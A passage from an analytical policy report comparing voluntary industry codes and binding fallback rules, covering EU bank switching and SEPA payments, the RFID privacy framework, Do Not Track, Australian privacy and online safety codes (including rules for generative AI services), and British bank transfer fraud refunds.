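The banks had been more punctual with an earlier request. In 2007 the Commission asked EBIC to make it easier for customers to switch banks within a country. EBIC adopted its Common Principles for Bank Account Switching the next year, and the European Commission (2008) welcomed them as a tangible benefit for consumers. National banking associations had until the end of 2009 to put them into practice, and EBIC stated that all of them had done so.

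The principles were reasonably precise. A customer could leave most of the work to the new bank, which would ask the old one for a list of standing orders and direct debits. The old bank had seven banking days to supply the list, free of charge. The new bank then had seven more to set up the payments and either send the customer's new account details to employers and utility companies or give the customer sample letters for doing so.

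BEUC checked whether 135 banks in the EU and Norway explained the switching service on their websites. *Easy switching* (2011) reports that the share with clear, complete and easily found information rose from 48% in May 2010 to 65% that November. Older national schemes may partly explain the better results, because countries such as the Netherlands, Ireland and the UK did well and had switching codes before the European one. None of the Spanish banks in the sample appeared to provide the information at all.

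The Commission's own test in 2011 was more revealing than bank websites, because branch staff may not know about a service that the website describes. The Commission hired researchers to send people posing as ordinary customers to banks. Of the 405 who tried to switch banks, only 19% managed to open a new account and transfer a standing order. In 71% of cases the new bank did not provide the switching service. The remaining attempts failed because the bank was slow to open an account, refused to open one or asked for payment.

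Banks objected that the sample was tiny compared with the number of account holders, and that the results seemed to conflict with an EU opinion survey. The Commission accepted that the sample was limited, but replied that the survey had measured people's interest in switching rather than what happened when they tried, and that national studies broadly agreed with its findings. With an average of 15 attempts per country, the test could not reliably rank countries. But in seven in ten attempts the bank did not offer the service, which is hard to explain if most banks were following the principles.

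By 2013 Ireland was the only country that had put switching rules into law. The Payment Accounts Directive made them binding across the EU from September 2016, nearly seven years after the voluntary principles took effect. The banks delivered their switching code on time, which may have prolonged the problem, because it took more than two years to establish that they were ignoring it. The fee talks failed visibly, and the Commission announced a law within weeks of the last deadline.

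Making it easier to switch banks did not necessarily lead people to switch. A Dutch service had redirected payments to customers' new accounts since 2004, yet few people in the Netherlands changed banks. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2013) attributed this partly to a belief that switching was difficult, although people who had used the service found it easy.

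### Common euro payments and the cost of going first

The payments project began in 2001, when a binding EU rule required banks to charge the same for a euro card payment or credit transfer whether or not it crossed a border. According to the *SEPA Migration Impact Assessment*, a review by the European System of Central Banks, the banks responded in 2002 by creating the European Payments Council. The council designed common payment schemes for what became the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), in which cross-border euro payments would work like domestic ones.

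In January 2008, the council launched the SEPA credit transfer, in which a payer sends money. The SEPA direct debit, which lets a company collect money from a customer's account with the customer's permission, followed in November 2009. Banks offered both alongside the old national systems, and nobody had to switch. *EU consults on Sepa migration deadlines* reported that the council initially expected a critical mass of payments to move to SEPA before 2011.

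By August 2010 the new format accounted for only 9.3% of credit transfers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) estimated that the move would take around 30 years at that rate, or 15 to 20 on more hopeful assumptions. At the pace of the previous six months, when the share rose from 6.2% to 9.3%, it would still have taken about 15 more years. Such straight-line forecasts are crude, because a network may spread faster as more people join.

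Banks that moved early had to pay for building the new system while keeping the old one running, because their customers and other banks still used national formats. Most of the savings would come only when everyone had moved and the old systems could close. Unlike the polluting firms in the earlier example, a bank that waited faced no tax or other penalty, so it made sense to let others go first. Banks were also unsure how they could charge one another for direct debits without breaking competition law.

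National public bodies made 20–25% of all electronic payments in the EU, so they could have helped, but they were even slower to switch than other users. The European Commission's *1st implementation report on the SEPA Roadmap for 2009–2012* (2010) put their use of the new credit transfer at 2.5% in February 2010, and only seven euro-area governments had drawn up a plan for moving their administrations to SEPA.

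Much of the industry eventually asked for a law, because a binding end date would force everyone to move together and spare early movers years of double costs. Banks were less keen on letting the Commission design the product. In comments published by PYMNTS, the European Payments Council's chairman, Gerard Hartsink, defended self-regulation and objected to the Commission's wish to decide what payments should be able to do. The banks largely kept their design because the Commission wrote technical requirements that their existing schemes could meet.

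### A legal date that also slipped

The Commission proposed the law in December 2010, and it took effect on 31 March 2012. As a regulation, it applied directly, without the national laws that a directive needs. Banks and their customers in the euro area had until 1 February 2014 to stop using the old formats.

Use of the new ones then rose much faster, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) recorded.

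| Month | Credit transfers in SEPA format | Direct debits in SEPA format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 2.9% | not yet launched | *EU consults on Sepa migration deadlines* |
| February 2010 | 6.2% | – | European Commission |
| August 2010 | 9.3% | – | European Commission |
| June 2013 | 40% | – | European Commission |
| October 2013 | 59.9% | 11.5% | European Commission |
| November 2013 | 64.1% | 26% | European Commission |

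Credit transfers took more than two and a half years to gain their first nine percentage points, then gained 24 in five months of 2013. Direct debits more than doubled in a single month. Information campaigns and ordinary network growth may explain part of this. But several large companies, including utilities that collect huge numbers of bills, had told the authorities that they planned to switch close to the legal deadline, which suggests that the deadline caused much of the increase.

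It also meant that many payers had put off switching until the end. Small businesses and local authorities were the least prepared. From 1 February, banks would have to refuse payments in the old formats, even though their systems could still process them. Those hurt would include small firms and consumers waiting for their money. With weeks to go, the Commission proposed letting banks accept the old formats for six more months.

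The Commission insisted that it had not changed the end date and was only adding a one-off transition period. On 9 January 2014 the euro area's central banks also said, in the ECB's *Statement of the Eurosystem on SEPA Migration End Date* (2014), that the 1 February date "remains". They presumably feared that anyone who heard the word "extension" would stop working on the migration. In practice the deadline had moved, since banks could lawfully use the old formats until 1 August and faced no penalties before then. The European Parliament's *Migration to Union-wide credit transfers and direct debits* (2014) called it a postponement.

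Even this short amendment took effect late, on 21 March, and applied retroactively from 31 January. For the seven weeks in between, banks that handled old-format payments were relying on a change not yet in force. The EU later faced similar pressure over AI Act rules that it eventually postponed.

The extension seems to have weakened the threat very little, since the euro area completed its move on 1 August 2014. Most credit transfers had already switched when the Commission proposed the delay, and the Commission had ruled out a second delay. Banks that had moved also wanted to stop paying for two systems. We cannot know how many of the stragglers would have met the February deadline if the EU had refused to extend it.

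The central banks judged SEPA a success, and the users they surveyed reported faster and cheaper payments across borders. But the central banks had promoted SEPA from the start, so their judgment was not independent. Consultants working for Britain's payments regulator estimated the cost of the transition at £10.2 billion, about 90% of it borne by banks and other payment providers. They found more efficient payments but only moderate evidence of stronger competition, and cautioned that many of the expected benefits might not have appeared yet.

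SEPA took about three years and seven months from the Commission's proposal to a completed changeover, including the extension, while the fee documents took nearly five and a half years from the Commission's proposal. SEPA was faster partly because it used a regulation, which saved the time member states would have spent on national laws. Probably more important, the banks had already written and tested the SEPA schemes, so the law only had to make people use them. For account fees, the failed talks had left the EU with almost no text to build on.

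## Privacy and online safety codes, 2009 to 2026

In May 2009, while Europe's banks were putting their switching code into practice, the European Commission asked industry for a text on radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which shops and transport systems use to identify goods and tickets. It set a deadline but, this time, did not threaten a law. Like Do Not Track, an American attempt to let people opt out of online tracking, the request had no fallback power behind it. Australia's privacy and online safety regulators can write the rules themselves if industry does not, so comparing the two groups of cases gives a rough idea of what such a power adds.

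### Twelve months to write a privacy assessment

An RFID tag is a chip with an antenna that transmits a number when it receives a reader's radio signal, so nobody has to touch or see it. A shop can use tags to count the coats in its stockroom. But if a tag still works after someone buys the coat, any reader within range can detect the same number again, and its operator can track the wearer without learning their name.

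The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 12 May 2009* (2009) asked member states to ensure that industry worked with civil society groups to write a framework for assessing these risks. Industry had 12 months from the recommendation's publication to submit the framework for endorsement to the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data-protection authorities. The Official Journal published the recommendation on 16 May 2009, so the framework was due by 16 May 2010.

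The recommendation was not binding and named no fallback, but the EU's 1995 data-protection directive already imposed duties wherever an RFID system handled personal data. The framework was supposed to show operators how to check a system, and they would give the authorities the result at least six weeks before launching it.

Retailers had a particular interest in how strict the assessment would be. Under the recommendation, they were to deactivate tags at the till, free of charge, unless the customer agreed to keep them working. But a retailer could leave the tags active if it found no likely threat to privacy in its assessment, so a lenient framework would have made it easy to avoid deactivating them.

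### An early draft that was not good enough

Industry representatives submitted *Industry Proposal Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2010) on 31 March 2010, more than six weeks early. On 13 July the authorities declined to endorse it. They had three main objections:

- No part of the draft explicitly required an operator to identify privacy risks. Without a list of risks, nobody could judge whether the proposed safeguards were adequate, as EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2010) explained. (EDRi, or European Digital Rights, is a network of campaign groups.)
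- The draft did not deal with tags that people carry away from the place where the operator uses them. The authorities considered a unique number on such a tag to be personal data, even if nobody knew the carrier's name.
- It gave no explicit way to apply the rule about deactivating tags at the till.

The EU's network security agency, ENISA, reviewed the draft the same month. It called the draft a "very good starting point" but found no tested method for assessing risk. According to EDRi's *Industry proposed RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework*, campaigners had already recommended a structured method of the kind used in computer security, but the drafters had not considered it suitable.

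The industry met the recommendation's 12-month deadline, which applied only to submitting a framework. The framework it submitted was inadequate, so the public had to wait longer for a final one. EDRi called this a clear delay because it understood that the final framework was due within the 12 months.

The industry submitted a new version on 12 January 2011. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 9/2011 on the revised Industry Proposal* (2011) describes how it works. An operator first goes through a decision tree that sorts its system into one of four levels. If people are unlikely to carry the tags and the system processes no personal data, the operator can stop there. If people are likely to carry them, it has to do at least a small-scale assessment, and systems that process further personal data need a full one. The assessment itself has four steps:

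1. Describe the system, including what data it holds and where the data goes.
2. Identify the risks by looking at each threat, how likely it is and what harm it could do.
3. Choose controls that respond to those risks.
4. Record the results, any remaining risks and the conditions under which the system may run.

The authorities endorsed this version on 11 February 2011, almost nine months after the original date, though they still disagreed with part of it. They thought most systems with tags that people carry required the full assessment, but the framework put some of them a level lower. They decided that experience could settle the matter, and asked the Commission to postpone or supplement its planned 2012 evaluation because the framework might need six months to take full effect.

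Nobody could force the industry to redraft, but it probably did so partly because the endorsement was worth having. The authorities behind the endorsement also enforced data-protection law in their own countries, so an operator that followed the endorsed method could expect fewer disputes with them. Redrafting was also less work than redesigning a product. GS1 (2011), the barcode standards organisation that led the drafting, reported that the main European retail associations and some of the companies expected to use RFID most had signed the framework. ENISA's director co-signed it at the ceremony on 6 April, according to the agency's *Signing Ceremony of the Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework* (2011).

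EDRi's later *ENDitorial* reported that, several weeks after the signing ceremony, a retailer's representative described a system that left tags working after sale, apparently with no other protection. This is thin evidence of poor compliance, since it concerns one company and the framework had until August to take effect, but it does show that the signing had changed little by then.

The EU made privacy assessments compulsory for high-risk uses of personal data in May 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The GDPR replaced the whole 1995 directive, so it was not a response to the RFID framework. It also encourages trade associations to write codes of conduct, which a data-protection authority can approve. It sets no deadline for these codes, and no authority has to write a code if an industry doesn't. The first EU-wide codes, for cloud computing, won approval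 only in 2021, but companies had to obey the regulation in the meantime.

### A signal that websites could ignore

Do Not Track had strong official support in the United States. In December 2010, FTC staff proposed letting people refuse online tracking with a single browser setting. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple added one to their browsers within months, and Google followed in November 2012.

When the setting is on, the technical information a browser sends with each request for a web page includes a line indicating that the user does not want to be tracked. Advertising and analytics companies whose code runs on the page receive the same line. The signal does not block anything, so each recipient decides whether to change what it does.

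In September 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose member companies and organisations write technical standards for the web, set up a group to define what a company should do on receiving the browser signal. It hoped to finish by mid-2012. In February 2012, at a White House event on privacy, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, pledged that its members would honour the signal and expected them to start doing so in about nine months. The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, said he expected consumers to have a working option by the end of the year.

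No binding rule backed either date. The White House asked Congress for a privacy law, which left the FTC in much the same position as it had been after its 1998 deadline for websites.

### What counts as tracking

Suppose someone reads about back pain on a news site and then looks at chairs in an online shop. An advertising company with code on both sites can connect the two visits and show the person an advert for an expensive chair. Most people in the W3C group accepted that the signal should stop the advert, but they disagreed about the company's record of the visits.

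Privacy advocates wanted Do Not Track to stop advertising companies from collecting a person's browsing history, with narrow exceptions such as preventing fraud. Much of the industry would then have lost the data it sold. Advertisers were willing to stop using the history to choose adverts, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research and product development. Under their proposal, a company could still log most of the sites a person visited after they switched on Do Not Track.

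Microsoft complicated the argument in mid-2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the signal by default. Honouring the signal would cost advertisers little while only people who sought out the setting used it, but a default could cover everyone with a new Windows computer. Advertisers replied that a default signal did not express the user's choice, and that October the alliance said its members need not honour Microsoft's. Their objection had some merit, since the draft standard also called for the signal to reflect the user's own decision. But the dispute suggests that the February pledge had depended on few people using the setting.

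The W3C group had not produced a standard by the end of 2012. In 2013 it rejected the advertisers' proposal for the compliance rules, and the alliance left that September. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that the W3C's chief executive promised "renewed momentum", while Peter Swire, who had just left as the group's co-chairman, doubted that the effort would succeed. The W3C then polled members on whether to continue. According to Consumer Watchdog, Microsoft was among those in favour, and two of the three co-chairmen wanted to finish a basic tool first and return to the other issues later.

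The group eventually wrote both documents it needed. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* defined the signal, and W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) set out practices that a website "may claim" to follow. By then, few companies wanted to make that claim. The group closed on 17 January 2019, and *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* attributes the closure to insufficient deployment, with no sign that more was coming.

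A draft notice closing the work on Do Not Track attributed the failure to a shortage of W3C members willing to implement the standard. Seltzer, of the W3C's staff, suggested citing a shortage of willing websites instead. IDESG's *Do Not Track*, a wiki page on online identity, says commercial interests in the W3C blocked the standard. These accounts partly agree, because many of the companies that would have had to obey the signal also had a say in what it meant.

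Do Not Track was late and then poorly followed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part in the talks, argued that they could have worked only if failure had left the advertising industry worse off than a deal (quoted by Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software). In the bargaining model, the Do Not Track talks are the case where the chance of a law is close to zero. The procedure also made stalling easy, because the W3C sought consensus among opponents. The RFID drafters had to satisfy one outside body and could rewrite the text among themselves.

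### California makes a signal binding

A state law finally gave a browser signal some force. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, gave residents the right to tell a business to stop selling their personal data. Rules from the state's attorney general, in force from August 2020, required businesses to treat a suitable browser signal as such a request.

Do Not Track's failure helped shape those rules. A 2013 California law had required websites to disclose how they responded to the old signal, and the attorney general's office found that most said they did not respond to it. The office concluded that businesses would very likely ignore a new signal too if the rules allowed it. It used the poor compliance with a voluntary measure to argue for a binding one, more than seven and a half years after the end of 2012.

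Browser makers, publishers and privacy researchers launched a replacement signal, Global Privacy Control, in October 2020. In July 2021 the California attorney general's office told businesses that they had to honour it. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in August 2022 to settle claims that included a failure to honour the signal. Another California law requires browsers to offer such a signal from 1 January 2027, so users will no longer need to install an extra tool or change browser.

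Global Privacy Control works in almost the same way technically as Do Not Track, so most of the difference between them is the penalty. Global Privacy Control is also narrower, since it stops a business from selling a person's data or sharing it for targeted advertising but still lets the business collect data for its own use. The statute had already defined this narrower right, so California's regulators did not have to settle the whole argument about what tracking means.

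### Australia's power to write the code

Australia's Privacy Act has a procedure for the situation in which the W3C got stuck. Since 2014 it has allowed the information commissioner, who enforces the Act, to take over the drafting of a privacy code:

1. The commissioner asks a body that represents the relevant organisations to write a code, and gives it at least 120 days. The commissioner can extend this period.
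2. The body consults the public and applies to have its code registered.
3. If it does not deliver, or the commissioner decides not to register what it delivers, the commissioner can write a code instead, provided this is in the public interest.
4. Once the commissioner registers a code, the organisations it covers must follow it, whoever wrote it.

The fallback therefore covers both late and inadequate codes. Poor compliance is handled through enforcement, because breaking a registered code breaches the Act. The code is thus voluntary only at the drafting stage, unlike Do Not Track, which stayed voluntary throughout. The commissioner can act but is not required to.

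Parliament gave the job of writing a children's privacy code directly to the regulator. A 2021 draft bill would have given online companies the first chance to write a privacy code that included protections for children, but it never became law. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 instead required the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) to write the children's code and register it within two years, by 10 December 2026.

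According to the OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code*, the office consulted children, parents, companies and researchers from January to August 2025 and published a draft on 31 March 2026. The law required at least 60 days for comments, and the OAIC allowed until 5 June. It received 135 written submissions, another 425 from children, young people, parents and carers who marked which provisions they liked or disliked, and 13 drawings from younger children.

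The draft would apply to social media, messaging services, games and many other websites that children are likely to use, but not to health services. By default, a service could collect only "strictly necessary" information about a child. Other uses would need time-limited consent, from a parent if the child is under 15, and children could ask a service to destroy their information (law firm Mallesons, *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code*, 2026). The text of the draft, OAIC's *Privacy (Children’s Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), also includes privacy assessments and a register of them, much like the RFID framework but with legal force. *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code* (Read, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) noted that the scope had grown to cover services such as school management systems and internet-connected baby monitors.

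On 5 December 2026, the OAIC had five days left to register the code. Its page on the code, which describes consultations up to August, still lists registration as due and a cost-benefit analysis as yet to be done. The code may take effect after it is registered, so the OAIC could meet the legal deadline even if companies get longer to comply.

Nobody asked industry to write this code, so no industry failure triggered it. The deadline applies to the regulator, the OAIC, and the Act gives no other body the job of finishing the code if the OAIC is late. Putting the regulator in charge removes industry's control over the timing, but the OAIC still has to consult and draft, which has taken nearly the whole two years.

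### Eight online safety codes, two refusals

Australia has also used a fallback power even where the industry did write codes. The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores and internet providers. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can ask trade associations to write a code for each section. The commissioner may register a code only if it provides appropriate safeguards for the community, and can otherwise issue a binding industry standard.

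In April 2022 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, requested codes on the worst kinds of illegal and harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. She gave the associations until September, then extended the deadline to 18 November. They submitted drafts for all eight sections that month. In February 2023 she told them that the drafts were unlikely to meet the legal test and asked for better ones.

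On 1 June 2023, Inman Grant announced that she had accepted five of the revised codes and refused two. One refused code covered messaging, email and online games, and the other covered a broad group of websites and apps, including online file storage. Her main objection was that neither contained a strong enough commitment to look for known child abuse images, which services can find by comparing files with a database of digital fingerprints. The extension had delayed the process by about ten weeks, but she turned to the fallback because the text of the two codes was inadequate.

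Inman Grant postponed her decision on the search engine code because the draft had not been written for search engines that could create text and images. Microsoft and Google had announced that they would build generative AI into search while the associations were finishing the code. The industry revised it, and she registered the new version in September 2023. It requires search companies to keep their AI features from producing child abuse material. The revision took about three months, which is quick compared with the formal rules in this history, though the industry knew she was already preparing standards for the two sections she had refused.

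### What the standards require of AI services

Inman Grant published two draft standards in November 2023 and the final versions in June 2024. The final standards took effect on 22 December 2024. The standard for websites and apps also covers much of generative AI, because online chatbots and image generators usually fall into that category.

The standard regulates AI services according to the risk that people will use them to make prohibited material. A service must build in safeguards if it can generate such material and its controls do not make the risk immaterial. This covers services such as "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. A general chatbot with effective controls can stay out of this category, which gives developers a reason to add controls before launch. Platforms that distribute AI models for download must also have and enforce rules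 against this kind of misuse.

The most disputed change between the draft and final standards concerned encryption. The draft required messaging and storage services to detect known abuse material where technically feasible. Apple, privacy groups and providers of encrypted services warned that this could push companies into scanning private messages or weakening their encryption. Under the final standards, no company has to build a systemic weakness into its service or break end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message unreadable to everyone except the sender and recipient. A company that cannot detect the material without doing so must take other steps against it.

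The regulator also weakened its draft under pressure from privacy groups as well as companies. But the final text still required companies to look for known material where they can do so safely, which was the main thing the industry's codes had lacked.

Enforcement has reached AI companies. In November 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner announced that a British-based company behind several popular nudify services had blocked Australian users after an official warning. Australians had been visiting its sites about 100,000 times a month. Hugging Face, a large American platform for sharing AI models, changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns, and now requires users who upload models to act to reduce such misuse. Both companies acted without a court case. The maximum penalty for breaking a standard is A$49.5 million. Blocking Australian users leaves a service available in other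 countries, and people can get around the block with software that hides their location.

Until recently, these codes and standards themselves set many of the detailed obligations. On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, which makes technology companies responsible for preventing online harm (Children of the Digital Age, *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm*, 2026). This duty could underlie the codes.

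### How much difference the power made

| Case | Date for the industry's text | Failure behind the response | What followed | Time from that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFID framework | 16 May 2010 | Inadequate | Endorsed second draft, February 2011 | 9 months |
| Do Not Track | End of 2012 | Late, then poorly followed | California's binding rule, August 2020 | 7 years 7 months |
| Australian codes for messaging and for websites and apps | September 2022, later November | Inadequate | Binding standards, December 2024 | 27 months |
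| Australian children's privacy | None | None | Regulator's own code, due 10 December 2026 | – |

The Australian standards took 27 months, less than a third as long as California's rule and about a third as long as the European law on bank fees. Very little of that time was spent deciding whether a binding rule was allowed. The industry's drafts and revisions took the first nine months, the regulator then took about a year to write the standards, and companies had six months to prepare.

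The subject probably also helped the Australian talks. Nobody there defended child abuse material, so the argument was about methods and encryption. Do Not Track threatened a source of income for many of the companies taking part, and a regulator with the power to write a standard in 2013 would have faced heavy lobbying. The RFID case also shows that an industry can produce an adequate text without a fallback, at least when writing it costs little and a respected body is willing to refuse a poor one.

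A later round of Australian codes is more suggestive. In June and September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner registered nine industry codes meant to keep children away from pornography and other harmful content, including sexual conversations with AI companion chatbots. She did not have to replace any of them with a standard this time. Companies had by then seen her refuse two codes and write the rules herself, which in the bargaining model should have made them willing to offer more. They had also seen Parliament vote in late 2024 to ban under-16s from holding social media accounts, so her earlier refusals were not their only reason to expect stricter rules if they offered too little.

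## British rules on bank transfer fraud, 2016 to 2026

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator relied on voluntary action for two measures against bank transfer fraud, but could force banks to adopt only one. It could order them to check the name on an account before a customer paid into it, but the law stopped it from ordering refunds for customers tricked by fraudsters. Binding rules eventually replaced the voluntary approach in both cases, and economists have since measured the effects of the refund rule in unusual detail.

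### Payments that the victim approves

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money to an account the fraudster controls. A house buyer, for example, may transfer the deposit to someone posing as their solicitor. Other victims pay the person they meant to pay, but the goods, investment or romance turns out to be fake. Most of these payments go through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, and the fraudster often moves the money through several more accounts before anyone notices.

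The law protected customers if a thief got into their account and made a payment, but not if they had approved the payment themselves. The firm that received the money had little reason to look for fraudsters among its customers, because it rarely bore any of the loss.

In September 2016 the consumer group Which? made a super-complaint, which lets certain organisations ask a regulator to investigate a market that is harming its users. The regulator found that banks could do more to spot suspicious incoming payments and needed to work together better when customers reported fraud. The industry agreed to collect figures and write common standards for handling these reports. Reported losses were £145.4 million in the first half of 2018 and £583.2 million in all of 2021. Many victims never report the fraud, so the true losses were higher.

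### A refund code due in September 2018

In November 2017 the Payment Systems Regulator proposed a code setting out when banks should refund victims, and wanted it in place by the end of September 2018. Consumer groups supported that date. According to the regulator's *Authorised push payment scams* (2018), most other respondents opposed the date or had concerns about it, because they thought there was too little time to agree the rules and change banks' systems. The banking trade association UK Finance and five payment firms also warned that customers might take less care if they expected a refund, that more fraudsters might attempt scams, and that payments might slow down.

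The regulator kept the September date for an interim code and moved the final one to early 2019. It appointed an independent chair, Ruth Evans, to lead a steering group with equal numbers of industry and consumer representatives. The group had to settle the hardest questions sooner. It was to decide by the end of April who should pay when neither the customer nor the bank was at fault, and by the end of June how careful customers had to be.

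The steering group published a draft on 28 September 2018. The final code took effect on 28 May 2019, eight months after the original target. The extra time allowed a public consultation on the draft, which the original timetable had left no time for, so the delay was probably worth accepting.

The regulator had said it would consider using its statutory powers if the group made too little progress. It later explained that the law did not allow any public body to require these refunds, so the threat was weaker than it sounded.

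### Who signed and who paid

Eight banking groups signed the code at the start, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide. The Co-operative Bank joined in December 2019, and by then the signatories handled more than 85% of Faster Payments transactions. Most firms that stayed out were smaller, and some objected to requirements such as a 24-hour helpline. TSB also stayed out, but it offered its own guarantee of refunds of up to £1 million unless the customer had been grossly negligent.

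Under the code, a signatory was to refund a customer who had acted appropriately. It could refuse if the customer:

- ignored an effective warning
- ignored a clear mismatch from the planned name check, once that service existed
- had no reasonable basis for believing that the payee, the goods or the business was genuine
- was a small business or charity that broke its own rules for approving payments
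- was grossly negligent in some other way.

Signatories were to expect less of vulnerable customers. Anyone who disagreed with a refusal could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

Under the code, receiving firms were to take reasonable steps to keep fraudsters from using their accounts, but sending firms (the victims' own banks) still bore more than 95% of refund costs, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2022).

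### Less than half of the money came back

Before the code, victims got back an average of 19% of their losses. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2021) reports the results for signatories over the code's first year and a half. The amounts returned include refunds from banks' own funds and money banks recovered from fraudsters' accounts.

| Period | Losses assessed under the code | Returned to victims | Share returned |
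|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to December 2019 | £101 million | £41 million | 41% |
| January to June 2020 | £127 million | £48 million | 38% |
| July to December 2020 | £175 million | £86 million | 49% |

The code had roughly doubled the share of losses that victims recovered, but victims still bore more than half. How much they recovered also depended heavily on their bank. In 2020 the average share returned ranged from 18% at one signatory to 64% at another, although their customers were broadly similar.

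The regulator found no close correlation between a bank's fraud losses and the share it refunded. This is evidence against the explanation that banks with low refund rates were better at stopping fraud and so were left mainly with cases in which the customer was reckless. The regulator also thought it unlikely that more than half of victims had acted irresponsibly, and the ombudsman had overturned many refusals. However, a low refund rate alone does not prove that a bank treated victims unfairly.

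The exceptions probably explain much of the variation, because banks had to decide for themselves what counted as a reasonable belief or an effective warning. The Lending Standards Board, the industry-funded body that oversaw the code, found that all nine signatories needed to improve their warnings and that customers often saw no warning. Some banks complained that they had to pay even when they had given good warnings and customers had ignored them.

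Refunds later improved. In 2023 signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other large banks refunded 17%, or 48% including TSB. These figures come from a different dataset, so the exact improvement among signatories since 2020 is unclear. By then the government had announced that refunds would become compulsory, which may have encouraged banks to pay more. Ombudsman decisions and public criticism may also have contributed.

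### Why refunds needed a new law

In March 2020, ten months after the code began, the regulator told the industry that results had to improve. It preferred banks to apply the code better. Failing that, the industry could write a duty to refund victims into the rules of Faster Payments. If neither happened, the regulator would consider acting itself. UK Finance replied in May by asking for legislation and for industries such as telecommunications to help prevent fraud.

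The regulator already had the power to give banks binding directions, but Regulation 90 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 prevented it from using that power to make them reimburse fraud victims. Under this rule, which came from an EU directive, a bank that sends money to the sort code and account number the customer provided has executed the payment correctly and is not liable for the customer's loss. The industry could have changed its own payment rules without waiting for Parliament, but it did not.

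After the Brexit transition period ended, Parliament could change the regulation, and in November 2021 the government promised to do so. *Government approach to authorised push payment scam reimbursement* (2022) set out a plan to make clear that Regulation 90 did not limit the regulator's powers over this kind of fraud. The plan would also make the regulator use those powers, requiring it to publish a draft requirement within two months of the change taking effect and impose a final one within six. Parliament passed the change in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The regulator settled the details in December 2023, and the rule took effect on 7 October 2024.

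The voluntary code ended more because of its poor results than because it was late. When the regulator proposed the binding rule in 2022, it pointed out that fraud was still growing, that victims got back less than half of their losses, and that many firms had not signed. It also criticised the differences between signatories and the weak incentives for receiving firms. The code's eight-month delay had ended more than three years earlier and had little to do with these problems.

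The binding rule came four and a half years after the regulator's warning and about six years after the code's first target date. Much of the delay was due to the need for new legislation, as with the European rules on account fees, but British victims had at least partial protection in the meantime.

### How the binding rule works

Every bank and payment firm that offers suitable accounts on Faster Payments now has to follow the same procedure:

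1. The victim reports the fraud to their own firm, which has two hours to notify the firm that received the money.
2. The victim's firm assesses the claim and normally has five business days to pay a refund. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day.
3. The receiving firm reimburses the victim's firm for half of the refund.

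A firm has to refund at most £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct an excess of up to £100. If someone loses £5,000 and their bank deducts the full excess, they get back £4,900, and the two firms each pay £2,450.

The firm can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in one of four ways: ignoring a clear warning, failing to report the fraud promptly, refusing reasonable requests for information, or refusing to involve the police when asked. Customers must also report the fraud within 13 months of the last payment. The firm cannot use the negligence exception or deduct the excess if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

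The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes with a seller. It also excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless the customer had lost control of the receiving account. The Bank of England introduced similar protection for CHAPS, the payment system people often use to buy a house.

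The equal split gave every firm a new reason to look for accounts that receive stolen money. Firms that had not signed the code also faced a large new cost in refunds to their own defrauded customers. This affected signatories less because they had already been paying many of those refunds.

### Fraud fell by about a fifth

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, published in July 2026, uses monthly data that 23 firms had to supply and interviews with 25 firms and other organisations. The 23 firms handled 95% of payments by volume and value.

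A comparison of fraud before and after the rule took effect used April to December 2023 and the 12 months from October 2024. It left out the months in between, when firms already knew the final rule and might have been preparing for it, and adjusted for the peak in fraud each summer. The value of fraud was about 21% lower after the rule took effect, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of small scams.

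UK Finance's figures show a rise in 2025, which seems to contradict this. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted it when the victim sent the money. Many claims that banks closed in 2025 probably concerned payments made before the rule, because victims of investment fraud may take an average of 18 months to report it. When the evaluators used claim dates and left out investment fraud, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

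Slow reporting also limits the main result. To make a fair comparison, the evaluators counted only fraud that victims reported within six months, which made up 80% of the value reported in 2023. They could not yet tell whether investment fraud, which often involves large sums, had fallen.

### No firms left to compare

The rule applied to all firms from the same day, so there is no control group of British firms still under the old system. The 21% is therefore a comparison with 2023, and some of the change may have other causes. For example, a separate law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer from 30 October 2024. The name-check service also reached more firms that month, though it had covered most transactions for years. Without the rule, fraud might have grown, since people were making more online payments and fraudsters had better AI tools. In that case, the 21% is an underestimate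 of the fraud the rule prevented.

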